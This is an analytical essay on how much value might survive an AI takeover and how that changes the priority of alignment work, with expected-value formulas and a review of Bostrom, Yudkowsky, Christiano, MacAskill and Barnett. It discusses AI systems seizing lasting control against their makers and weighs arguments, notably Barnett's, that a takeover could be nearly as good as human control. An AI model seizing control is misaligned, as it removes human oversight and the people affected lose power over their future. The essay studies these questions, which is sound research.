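# How the value left after an AI takeover changes the priority of alignment

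## Why takeover was counted as the loss of everything

The residual value of an AI takeover is the expected value of the future that follows it, on a scale from 0, for human extinction with no successor, to 1, for the best feasible future. Much of the early writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence assumed a residual value near 0. Some funders and researchers use this assumption when they choose what to work on. If a takeover destroys about as much value as extinction does, preventing one belongs near the top of any list of the world's problems, but other problems may take priority if it destroys much less.

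A takeover here means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future against the wishes of the people who built them, whether or not humans survive. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do what the people responsible for them intend. This is difficult partly because developers can train a system to increase things they can count, such as profits or clicks, but have no comparable measure of good government or a life that goes well. A system trained on the things they can count may end up pursuing something its makers never meant.

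A takeover matters in the long run only if the AI's control lasts, so the argument depends on lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power become close to permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on long-term priorities, lists several possible lock-in events: a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, the division of resources in space and, ahead of these, a handover of control from humanity to AI. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died, but software need not die and can copy its goals exactly.

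An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that, if the worst happened, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". What follows relies mostly on the second half of that definition.

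### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who try to do the most good with limited money or time often compare problems on three measures. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it, which determines how far one more dollar or one more person stretches the total. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra unit of resources does:

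good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The measures can favor different problems. Suppose solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units of good and $100 million a year already goes into it, while solving problem B would be worth 200 units and $10 million a year goes into it. In both fields, each 1 percent increase in funding solves a further 0.1 percent of the problem. Another $1 million is a 1 percent increase for A and yields 1 unit. For B, it is a 10 percent increase and yields 2 units, so the money does more good there, even though B is the smaller problem, because B has less funding.

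Problems may differ in neglectedness and tractability by factors of ten or a hundred, sometimes more. One problem can outrank nearly all others regardless of how neglected or tractable each is only if its scale is many orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Bostrom argued that the scale of existential risk is that large.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the resources that go unused while humanity stays on one planet. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that others had already argued was feasible, each star could power around 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second of delay in settling it. If only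 biological humans count, and each star supports 10 billion of them, a second of delay still loses more than 10¹³ potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though delay wastes resources. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Existential risk affects whether settlement happens at all, so all of its value is at stake, and a delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable period were one billion years and value built up evenly across it, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Over several billion years, the same delay would lose a smaller share, and Bostrom judged a one-point reduction in risk to be worth more than ten million years of delay.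 No policy could plausibly slow technology by even a small fraction of that time.

The argument is simplest under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Bostrom thought views that prize friendship, character or beauty also support it, provided they don't count a person for less because many other happy people exist or because she lives late. The argument is weaker for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction takes an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion people (the 2003 population), which is terrible but roughly comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. Bostrom added that if people now alive have some chance of surviving to enjoy life after space has been settled, the stakes for them are enormous again, though they then have reason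 to want speed as well as safety.

He later condensed the conclusion into a rule of thumb, Maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between better and worse OK outcomes, which *Beyond Existential Risk* criticizes, or between better and worse catastrophes.

### Takeover in the same class as extinction

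*Astronomical Waste* equates safety with the probability that colonization will eventually occur. An asteroid or an engineered virus that killed everyone would reduce that probability, but an AI takeover might not. An AI system with lasting control and large ambitions could spread through the same galaxies and use the same stars, so their energy would not go to waste in Bostrom's physical sense. Whether anything of value was lost would then depend on what the AI did with that energy. Getting from "preventing extinction outranks almost everything" to "preventing takeover outranks almost everything" therefore requires a further premise, that a universe controlled by unaligned AI is worth about as little as an empty one.

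In Bostrom's 2002 paper, the premise is built into the classification of existential risks. One of its four categories, "bangs," covers sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence there, alongside nuclear war and designer pathogens. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But that machine is intelligent and originated on Earth, so by the letter of the definition intelligent life has not gone extinct, unless the machine doesn't count as life or its existence has no value.

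Bostrom also listed much the same scenario, as "flawed superintelligence", among the "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilization arises but realizes only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The scenario fits better in this category. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable, so classing takeover as a catastrophe was a value judgement from the start. A shriek could in principle retain some value, but the maxipok rule ignores it. Under that rule, a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of takeover counts the same as a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a lethal pandemic, whatever an AI civilization would be worth.

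The habit of counting takeover as the loss of everything has continued even as confidence in Maxipok has weakened. *Beyond Existential Risk* opposes Maxipok, yet its example of an existential catastrophe is a misaligned superintelligence that keeps humans alive the way humans keep giant pandas, and creates a future "of near zero value". The example stipulates that value. If the future held a third of the value of a good one, whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much loss counts as drastic.

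### The case for a value near zero

Several writers have argued for counting the value left after a takeover as zero, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on alignment, has done so longest. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.) On this account, humans care about many things that can't substitute for one another, so a designer who left out only one could end up with a future that is dull, pointless or empty. The worth of a future is then like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. If it were like a sum, losing one of ten equal parts would leave nine-tenths of the worth. Much of the disagreement about residual value is about which of these models is more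 accurate.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the matter in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to people who would welcome AI successors. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are merely loyal to their own species. They say they care about minds of any kind, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing a human would want, and they hope humanity will one day build superintelligence and live alongside strange new civilizations. They expect a takeover to be a disaster even by that broader standard.

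Those who counted takeover as the loss of everything had reasons that build on one another. A superintelligence may not be conscious, in which case its own successes are good for nobody. If it is conscious, it probably won't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, since that is only one of a vast number of aims it might have. And most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, meaning that they place no value on the existence of minds unlike themselves. An AI of that sort, if it had a head start and wanted resources, would prevent anyone else's civilization from arising within its reach. These reasons rest on the idea that flourishing is a specific arrangement of matter, which over cosmic stretches of time will exist only where something powerful wants it to, and that intelligence alone doesn't make a mind want it.

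Soares makes the point with a parable aimed at an engineer who takes comfort that an AI's goals will at least be complex. In the parable, an AI burns the biosphere for fuel, takes over the stars of young alien civilizations, and covers galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures act out distorted remnants of its training. The shows are complex in the technical sense, because no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, but nobody is watching them and the AI never had feelings.

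This is an effective warning against assuming that smarter means better, but it falls somewhat short as support for a value of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about what is likely, whereas residual value is an expected value, which also counts unlikely outcomes. Suppose a takeover had a 90% chance of ending in dead galaxies and a 10% chance of ending in a civilization half as good as the best feasible one. Its residual value would be 0.05, which is small but still an astronomical quantity by Bostrom's reckoning. The parable also contains a reason to go below zero, because an AI that destroys alien civilizations does harm that a pandemic on Earth would not. Neither adjustment establishes the true figure, but zero seems to be more a convenient approximation than a finding.

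### The first doubts

In May 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published an essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He asked which AIs would make good successors to humanity, and his best guess was that this was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time. Many people in machine learning assumed that intelligent descendants would be fine, while many in alignment dismissed the idea. Christiano thought neither group had faced how hard the question is.

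Whether any unaligned AI could be good is a separate question from whether the kind developers are likely to build would be. Christiano offered a thought experiment about the first question. Suppose people could simulate a planet like Earth, let evolution run until a civilization appeared, and hand that civilization control of the real world. Its values would differ from human ones but come from the same sort of process, and someone who did not know which of the two species she would belong to would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Now suppose the simulators release only civilizations that would do the same for others. Across many worlds that follow this policy, the same collection of values ends up in charge, though on different planets, and no world has to risk building an AI whose goals nobody shares. Christiano did not expect anyone to do this. If the reasoning holds, though,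 at least one kind of unaligned AI is about as good as an aligned one, and it becomes worth finding out which kinds are and which are not. Knowing this would give humanity a fallback in case alignment fails.

Christiano was much less hopeful about the AIs that companies would build by default. He thought the optimists were picturing AI as humanity's children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which he offers corporations as an equally fair comparison: "it's just as realistic to imagine automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe", doing its own strange analogue of maximizing profit. He allowed that this might be intrinsically valuable, but said it certainly wasn't obvious. He thought neither analogy was accurate, and he still preferred aligned AI, partly because it leaves the decision about successors open.

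The later essay is more sympathetic to unaligned AI than Christiano was, and it points out a gap in Bostrom's argument. An asteroid would leave the universe empty of complex life, but an AI catastrophe would probably replace human civilization with an AI civilization, so the reasoning that makes the asteroid so terrible doesn't automatically apply to AI. The essay says people usually overlook this difference because they picture a stereotypical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Its evidence for this explanation is weak, a poll of the writer's Twitter followers, but the logical point doesn't depend on it.

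Christiano doubted that a moderate correction for the value left after a takeover would matter much. He reasoned that if an unaligned AI's future were half as good as the one humans would make, avoiding it would be half as important as avoiding extinction, and that a factor of two would not be decisive. Whether a factor of two is decisive depends on how close the competing causes are in importance, and the right factor may not be two.

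## Where residual value enters the expected-value calculation

The calculation behind Christiano's factor of two also works for any other share. It requires a scale with a fixed zero and an estimate of how good the human future would be.

### The scale

In *Supplement*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. He also puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A best feasible future is one so good that you would expect only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one (the 99.99th percentile). A future could in principle score above 1, and it would score below 0 if its suffering outweighed everything good in it.

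Let v be residual value and h be human-controlled value, which is the expected value of the future, on the same scale, if humans or successors they choose keep control. Each is a probability-weighted average over everything that might happen in that case. So h covers futures in which humans do well, but also futures in which they avoid a takeover and then die in a war, or spend the resources of whole galaxies on things of little worth. The residual ratio, v/h, is the share of human-controlled value that would remain after a takeover.

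A ratio of two values is meaningful only if the zero point isn't arbitrary, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Expected-value reasoning doesn't set a zero point, because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change which action is best. Here, zero is the value of extinction. The quantity 1 − v/h is therefore the loss from takeover (h − v) divided by the loss from extinction (h − 0), and this ratio of losses stays the same under either change.

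Some comparisons need a zero point other than extinction. If aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe, a worthless AI that displaced them would score below extinction. MacAskill therefore suggests setting zero at a takeover by non-sentient AIs with a pointless goal. This changes the residual ratio. Suppose that, with extinction at zero, such a takeover scores −0.1, the average takeover 0.05 and the average human-controlled future 0.5. The residual ratio is 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent. With the pointless takeover at zero, the average takeover scores 0.15 and the average human-controlled future 0.6, so the ratio rises to 25 percent while the difference between them stays at 0.45.

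### What a percentage point is worth

Let p be the probability of takeover, and suppose humans keep control otherwise. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p)h + pv

Lowering p by a small amount d adds d(h − v). If takeovers were worth nothing, it would add dh. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which residual value shrinks the worth of alignment:

(h − v)/h = 1 − v/h

With h at 0.5, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point has these effects:

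| v | v/h | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.0045 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, a takeover is as good as human control, so someone who cares only about the long-run total has no reason to prevent one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* comes close to this conclusion when it calls alignment work plausibly near neutral for total utilitarians. If v were negative, the factor would exceed 1, and reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would matter more than reducing extinction risk by the same amount.

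*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) leaves v, the value of the future after a takeover, out of this calculation. The note is from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and asks whether people should prepare for that transition to come early or late. It values a cut in takeover risk at the size of the cut times the value of the future without a takeover, which treats v as zero. If v is positive, the gain is smaller, because v must be subtracted from the value of the future without a takeover before multiplying by the size of the cut.

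### Small against the best future, large against the human one

A v of 0.02 is negligible compared with the best feasible future. It may still matter for ranking causes, because that depends on h, and some estimates of h are low.

In the Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated the value of the future without an AI takeover, for several dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. They assumed that nearly all expected value lies in near-best futures and that reaching one requires four things. First, no group of fewer than 20 people must end up with almost all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe, such as a war or a pandemic, must ruin civilization's prospects. Third, enough people with good enough values must hold power. Fourth, those people must avoid fixing their values too early and must bargain successfully with people who want something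 else. For automation by 2027, Taylor put the four probabilities at 76, 97, 57 and 50 percent, which multiply to an h of 0.21. MacAskill put them at about 80, 98.5, 16 and 34.5 percent, which multiply to 0.044. For 2035, the results are 0.27 for Taylor and 0.068 for MacAskill.

Taylor and MacAskill describe many of the inputs as guesses and say they might order the dates differently if they repeated the exercise on another day. Still, the gap between their answers shows how much h matters. If v is 0.02, the residual ratio for 2027 is about 10 percent on Taylor's estimate and 45 percent on MacAskill's. If v is 0.05, the ratio is 24 percent on Taylor's estimate, and a takeover would be better than human control on MacAskill's.

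Residual value also affects the question Forethought set out to answer. Without v, a one-point cut in takeover risk is worth 54 percent more with automation in 2035 than in 2027 on MacAskill's figures, and 29 percent more on Taylor's. If v were 0.02 in both years, these differences would rise to 100 percent on MacAskill's figures (0.048 against 0.024) but only to about 32 percent on Taylor's (0.25 against 0.19).

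Such comparisons are fair only if v and h are measured by the same standard. Taylor and MacAskill give a future no credit for being merely pleasant, so the matching v would be the chance that a takeover leads to a near-best future, which could be far below 0.02. Pairing a strict h with a lenient v makes takeover look better than it is. Another error is possible when someone says that an AI civilization would keep 20 percent of the value and means 20 percent of what humans would have achieved. That figure is already v/h, so dividing it by h again would inflate it.

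MacAskill counts an outcome as "near zero" if its value is within 0.001 of zero, and he treats 0.01 as a reasonable low estimate for the average future that avoids such an outcome. If h were as low as 0.01, a takeover future worth 0.001 would only just count as near zero and would still be a tenth as good as the average human future.

There is a further question about which h to use. Alignment work only matters in worlds where it makes the difference between takeover and human control, and those may be worse than average. MacAskill has an example about existential catastrophes in general. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the future is worth 0.19 if none occurs. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and the future is worth 0.01. The plain average of the two futures is 0.10. But a catastrophe that someone's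 work has just averted probably threatened a badly run world, by odds of 19 to 1. The future that the work saved is therefore worth, on average,

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

which is about a fifth of the plain average. Suppose the catastrophe is a takeover, and v is 0.01 in both worlds. The residual ratio that applies to alignment work is then 53 percent, although dividing 0.01 by the plain average would suggest 10 percent.

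MacAskill also gives a reason to adjust h upward. It may be possible to get far more out of each unit of computation than anyone does now. If so, AI abilities would probably grow faster, making takeover more likely, and the same computation could also produce more value. More value would then be at stake in worlds with a high risk of takeover. He finds the argument from badly run worlds stronger, though he grants that this is debatable. Better algorithms would presumably help an AI civilization too, so v would rise with h and their ratio might change little.

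### When alignment loses its lead

A discount on alignment changes what someone should work on only if another cause is close behind. Suppose that with v at 0, an extra unit of effort on alignment does k times as much good as an extra unit on the runner-up. A positive v multiplies alignment's figure by 1 − v/h. If the runner-up's worth doesn't depend on v, the two causes tie when

k(1 − v/h) = 1

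which means v/h = 1 − 1/k. Above that ratio, alignment has lost its lead.

| Alignment's lead at v = 0 (k) | Residual ratio at which the lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Christiano's judgement that a factor of two would not be decisive implies, in these terms, that k is above 2. That may well have been right in 2018, but k can change even if nobody learns anything about AI values. Residual value affects the scale of the alignment problem but not its tractability or neglectedness. As more money goes into alignment, it becomes less neglected, and k falls unless funding for the runner-up grows as fast. A residual ratio of 30 percent does not change the ranking when k is 10, but reverses it when k is 1.25.

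The condition about the runner-up holds for work that makes human-controlled futures better, because that work adds value only if no takeover happens. It fails for work to prevent a pandemic that would leave no successor. The people saved might later lose control to AI, so their survival is worth more if v is high. As v rises, the value of this runner-up therefore rises while the value of alignment falls, and alignment loses its lead at a lower ratio than the table shows.

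The break-even point applies to the next unit of effort, so a funder who passes it shouldn't necessarily move the whole budget. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending on a problem buys the same amount of progress. The best split then gives each cause money in proportion to what a doubling there is worth. Suppose also that one funder provides all the money for two causes, $100 million in total, and values a doubling of alignment work four times as much as a doubling of the other. Alignment should get $80 million. If the funder then decides that v/h is 50 percent, the stakes halve, and a doubling of alignment work is worth only twice as much as a doubling of the other. Alignment should then get about $67 million, a sixth less than before.

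### Splitting the impact of an action

Real projects often change several things at once. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi separate the effects with a formula. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the same time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe given the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if none occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. With catastrophe set at zero, the action adds PxKx − PbKb, which equals

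(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

An action can improve one part while worsening the other. In one of the paper's examples, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5 percent worse at all later times. If there are no other risks, the existential impact is 0.01Kb and the trajectory impact is −0.05Kb, so the net impact is −0.04Kb, even though Maxipok recommends the world government.

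This formula has no place for v, because catastrophe counts as zero. MacAskill classes a takeover as a catastrophe if it leaves a future of near-zero value. If it leaves more, it is one of the other futures that K averages over. The same alignment project may therefore have existential impact against one kind of AI and trajectory impact against another, which he admits can be unintuitive. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided against it for two reasons. The line is blurry, and the value left after humans lose control would not be close to zero, so the simplification he wanted would fail. He also thinks some people should work to raise that value.

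To compare alignment with other causes, though, it helps to divide futures by who controls them, blurry line or not, and to give v a term of its own. MacAskill and Assadi don't take this step, but it follows easily from theirs. Let P now stand for the probability of avoiding takeover, K for the expected value of the future if humans keep control (so that Kb is h), and v for its expected value if they don't. The total is PK + (1 − P)v. Subtracting the baseline's total from the action's, and rearranging, gives

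(Px − Pb)(Kb − vb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(vx − vb)

The terms correspond to different kinds of work:

- (Px − Pb)(Kb − vb) is the gain from preventing takeover.
- Px(Kx − Kb) is the gain from improving human-run futures.
- (1 − Px)(vx − vb) is the gain from improving takeover futures.

If v is zero with and without the action, the formula has the same form as MacAskill and Assadi's.

Suppose the baseline risk of takeover is 30 percent, human-controlled futures are worth 0.5 and takeover futures 0.1. A government considers moving all advanced AI development into one closely supervised project. Supervision would cut the risk to 28 percent. It would also leave power in fewer hands, which lowers the value of human-controlled futures to 0.49. And researchers would have time to give the systems somewhat better values in case control fails, which raises v to 0.12. The changes come to

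| Kind of gain | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing takeover | 0.02 × 0.4 | 0.0080 |
| Improving human-run futures | 0.72 × (−0.01) | −0.0072 |
| Improving takeover futures | 0.28 × 0.02 | 0.0056 |
| Total | | 0.0064 |

Someone who assigned takeover zero value throughout would credit the project with 0.0100 for preventing it, subtract 0.0072, and get 0.0028. That is less than half the true figure, even though this calculation overstates the benefit of preventing takeover.

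### An average over very different takeovers

The single number v covers events that have little in common besides a loss of human control. The AI might kill everyone and run factories that benefit nobody, or it might fill galaxies with happy minds. Human survival doesn't determine where a takeover falls in that range. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that people who survived a takeover would still have lost power, and that the future would probably be much less good because the resources of space would be put to worse use.

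*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the view that almost all futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good. Even if this view is true, residual value need not be zero, because v is then roughly the probability that an AI takeover leads to an extremely good future. Likewise, h is roughly the probability that human control leads to one.

Anyone unsure about both v and h should average each before dividing v by h. Suppose humans are equally likely to use space well, with h at 0.5 and v at 0.05, or to squander it, with both at 0.02. The residual ratio is 10 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second, which averages to 55 percent. But if humans would squander the future, little depends on whether they or the AI control it, so that case should count for less. The average v is 0.035 and the average h is 0.26, so the ratio to use in the discount is 13 percent.

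An average also doesn't show how much there is to learn. In the earlier example, a takeover has a 10 percent chance of leaving a civilization half as good as the best feasible one and otherwise leaves nothing, so v is 0.05. If h is 0.5, v would also be 0.05 if every takeover were certain to leave a tenth of the value of a human-controlled future. For someone choosing a cause today, the two situations are equivalent because both reduce the value of alignment work by 10 percent.

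Research on how much value takeovers leave could change the choice only if that amount is uncertain. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 2 on alignment if takeovers leave nothing, and 1 on the runner-up. With the 10 percent discount, alignment is worth 1.8 and still wins. If every takeover leaves a tenth of the value, no finding can improve on that choice. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that takeovers leave nothing and a 10 percent chance that they leave everything. A funder who could find out in advance would stay with alignment in the first case and achieve 2, and would switch to the runner-up in the second and achieve 1 instead of 0. The average is 1.9, so the answer is worth up to 0.1, or about 6 percent of what the effort achieves without it. If alignment were worth 10 instead of 2, the answer would still be worth up to 0.1, but that is only about 1 percent of the total.

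## The argument that alignment is close to neutral on an impartial view

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argued in April 2024 that, for a total utilitarian, takeover futures may be about as good on average as human-controlled ones. He made the argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, partly as a reply to *Astronomical Waste*. It has five steps:

1. Total utilitarianism gives no extra weight to human preferences.
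2. AIs that took over would probably be conscious, or have preferences that count morally.
3. Developers train AIs largely on human data, so the AIs' values would not be random.
4. Humans in control would spend most resources on their own consumption and little on creating as much well-being as possible.
5. So v/h is near 1, and alignment work is about neutral on this view.

Barnett does not use the notation v/h. He calls the value of alignment work "very uncertain" on this view, so the fifth step is tentative.

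Barnett supports alignment work for the sake of the people alive when advanced AI arrives, who might die in a takeover and would gain from AIs that share their preferences. He argues that people who care only about total well-being have weak reasons to expect more of it under human control than in an AI civilization, though he doesn't claim to know that an AI civilization would be good.

### Who counts

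A being matters in hedonistic utilitarianism if it is conscious, and in preference utilitarianism if it has preferences, regardless of its species. Barnett adds that alignment changes what AIs want, and that powerful AIs will probably get what they want whether or not they are aligned, so it is unclear why alignment should raise total utility.

Some people who reject total utilitarianism agree with Barnett about what it implies. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, says the theory could favor replacing humans with AIs that get more well-being from the same resources, and argues that this is a reason to keep utilitarians from guiding AI development. This is an objection to the moral theory, so it gives total utilitarians no reason to disagree with Barnett.

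Being impartial between humans and AIs is different from being impartial between human control and AI control, though. Humans who kept control could create enormous numbers of happy AIs. The commentary describes a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds with a far greater capacity for well-being get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would have little reason to object to that future. If humans chose it, its value would count toward h, because h includes futures run by successors that humans choose. The comparison therefore depends on who is more likely to fill the universe with beings whose lives go well, which impartiality can't settle.

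### Whether AI successors would be conscious

On the hedonistic version, a takeover has no value if the AIs have no experiences and create no beings that do. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, and his main evidence is the octopus. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor, a primitive flatworm, before the Cambrian explosion some 530 million years ago, and their brains share almost no inherited structures. If both are conscious, consciousness has evolved at least twice, so it probably isn't an accident of one lineage.

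He also points out that most theories of consciousness give little weight to anything unique to biology. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. An AI could work the same way, whatever its values.

The octopus is weaker evidence about AI than about animals. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this objection in the discussion below the essay. Octopuses and humans both evolved by natural selection, and both have brains that must learn while they act. In current AI training, learning and thinking are separate processes. An algorithm scores the model's output and adjusts the model's internal numbers, but the model doesn't receive the score as an input, so it has nothing obviously comparable to an animal's pain. Pleasure and pain may be evolution's solution to a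 problem that AI developers don't have. Shah gave this idea a probability of only about 20 percent and said he had made the number up.

A more sweeping reply starts from Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence as the ability to steer the world toward goals. On this picture, consciousness, joy and curiosity are among the things humans want, but they aren't part of what makes humans effective at achieving goals, so a better optimizer could do without them. Even if consciousness had evolved many times, that wouldn't show that optimizers need it, because evolution might have attached it to a part of animal minds other than the one that optimizes. But the reply assumes that the optimizing part can work without the rest, which is as unproven as Barnett's view that consciousness comes with complexity.

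Doubt about whether unaligned AIs would be conscious lowers v but doesn't necessarily make it negligible. Barnett considered a critic who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70 percent confident that unaligned AIs would be. If the two futures were otherwise equal, v/h would be 70 percent, and alignment would be worth 30 percent of what it is worth when v is zero. Barnett replied that the futures might differ in other ways, because AIs could be more conscious than humans or produce more well-being from the same energy or matter. This is possible, but he offered less evidence for it than for AI consciousness itself.

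Preference utilitarians can avoid much of this dispute, since on their view an AI's goals might count even if it feels nothing. Barnett compares an AI's wish for a paperclip with a person's wish for a luxury watch. He says that neither object is valuable in itself, but that satisfying the wish for it can be. The comparison doesn't settle how much each wish counts. A single AI that wants a galaxy full of paperclips has one very large preference, and it is far from obvious that satisfying it is worth as much as satisfying the ordinary wishes of trillions of people.

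### Values learned from human data

Aligned and unaligned AIs would probably go through similar pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from mostly human writing. Barnett therefore expects an unaligned AI's preferences to imperfectly resemble those implicit in that writing. He grants that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. This concession is significant because a system that predicts what people write has to model cruelty as well as kindness.

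The kind of failure Barnett has in mind matters. In the discussion, Shah asked what he meant by an unaligned AI, and thought his position might amount to saying that alignment had gone fairly well. Barnett compared an unaligned AI to an employee who doesn't share all of the employer's preferences but is docile and fits into the surrounding culture. He expected companies to keep training AIs to be agreeable even if every alignment researcher quit. But an AI that docile would not take over, and the AIs that do take over may have stranger values than most.

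Shah also offered a toy model of what happens when someone draws values afresh. Suppose a million different value systems fit humanity's moral concepts. Humans hold 1,000 of them, with equal weight, and utilitarianism is one of the 1,000. An unaligned AI holds S value systems, drawn at random from the same million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets 1/S of the weight. Its expected weight is

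(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

regardless of S. Among humans its weight is 1/1,000. If value is proportional to weight, v/h is 0.1 percent, even though every one of the AI's values is recognizably human.

The result depends on treating utilitarianism as an arbitrary draw, which Barnett rejects. He thinks that wanting to create many good experiences is a simple idea that other minds could easily arrive at, much as different civilizations might all build pyramids. If AIs on average gave it half as much weight as humans do, v/h would be 50 percent in the same model. Shah said the model didn't capture his full view either. He wanted to show why someone with particular values should, other things being equal, prefer keeping them to drawing new ones. He expected AIs to be less utilitarian mainly because human utilitarianism seems to depend on feeling pleasure, pain and empathy, and an AI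 might lack some or all of these.

Barnett replied that reduced empathy doesn't seem to make people less utilitarian. He said that, anecdotally, explicit utilitarianism is more common among autistic people, whom others often describe as less prone to share emotions. Shah thought this comparison was weak evidence about AIs, because almost all humans have at least some empathy and an AI might have none. He seems right about that. But if minds different from ours will tend to lack things we have, as he argues, then AIs will also tend to lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism.

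### What humans would do with the resources

Barnett expects humans to be poor utilitarians. Few people endorse utilitarianism, and most show little desire to add conscious beings to the universe other than their own children, whom fewer people now want. When people do create large numbers of conscious beings, it is usually for another purpose, such as raising animals for food. Many would also rather preserve wild habitats than change them to help the animals living there. Protected land could in principle hold datacenters that run immense numbers of conscious AIs, so an AI that cared less about nature might create more well-being than one that obeyed humans.

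Barnett thinks ordinary economic demand will shape the future more than moral views will. He had earlier noted that the median American household devoted 3.1 percent of its spending to gifts and charity in 2019, and argued that people today are much richer than their ancestors but not obviously more altruistic. If aligned AIs mostly make existing people richer, whether those AIs are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious AIs are cheaper to use. The same pressures would apply in an AI civilization. In either case, conscious experience would be a by-product of economic activity, and Barnett sees no reason to expect more of it when the consumers are human.

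By-products can be harmful, as factory farming shows, and Barnett has suggested that AIs able to suffer might be more productive. If human-controlled and AI-controlled civilizations both relied on such AIs for labor, the suffering would lower h and v by similar amounts.

Barnett notes that aligned AI might enrich a fairly small number of humans, while a takeover might produce a far larger population of AIs who each consume less. Total utilitarians would generally prefer the larger population if its members' lives were good enough.

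### Value made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the main objection in the discussion below *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He expects nearly all value to come from people who deliberately try to create it. Computation designed to produce the best possible lives could create far more well-being than the same amount used to run an economy. If so, what most people buy barely affects h, which depends instead on the minority who care about creating good lives.

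Suppose that resources devoted to creating well-being yield 1 per unit, and that everything else yields 0.01 per unit as a by-product. Suppose also that AIs devote nothing to creating well-being after a takeover, so that v is 0.01. If humans devote a share s, then

h = s + 0.01(1 − s)

| Share humans devote to creating well-being | h | v/h | Worth that alignment keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
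| 1% | 0.0199 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.208 | 5% | 95% |

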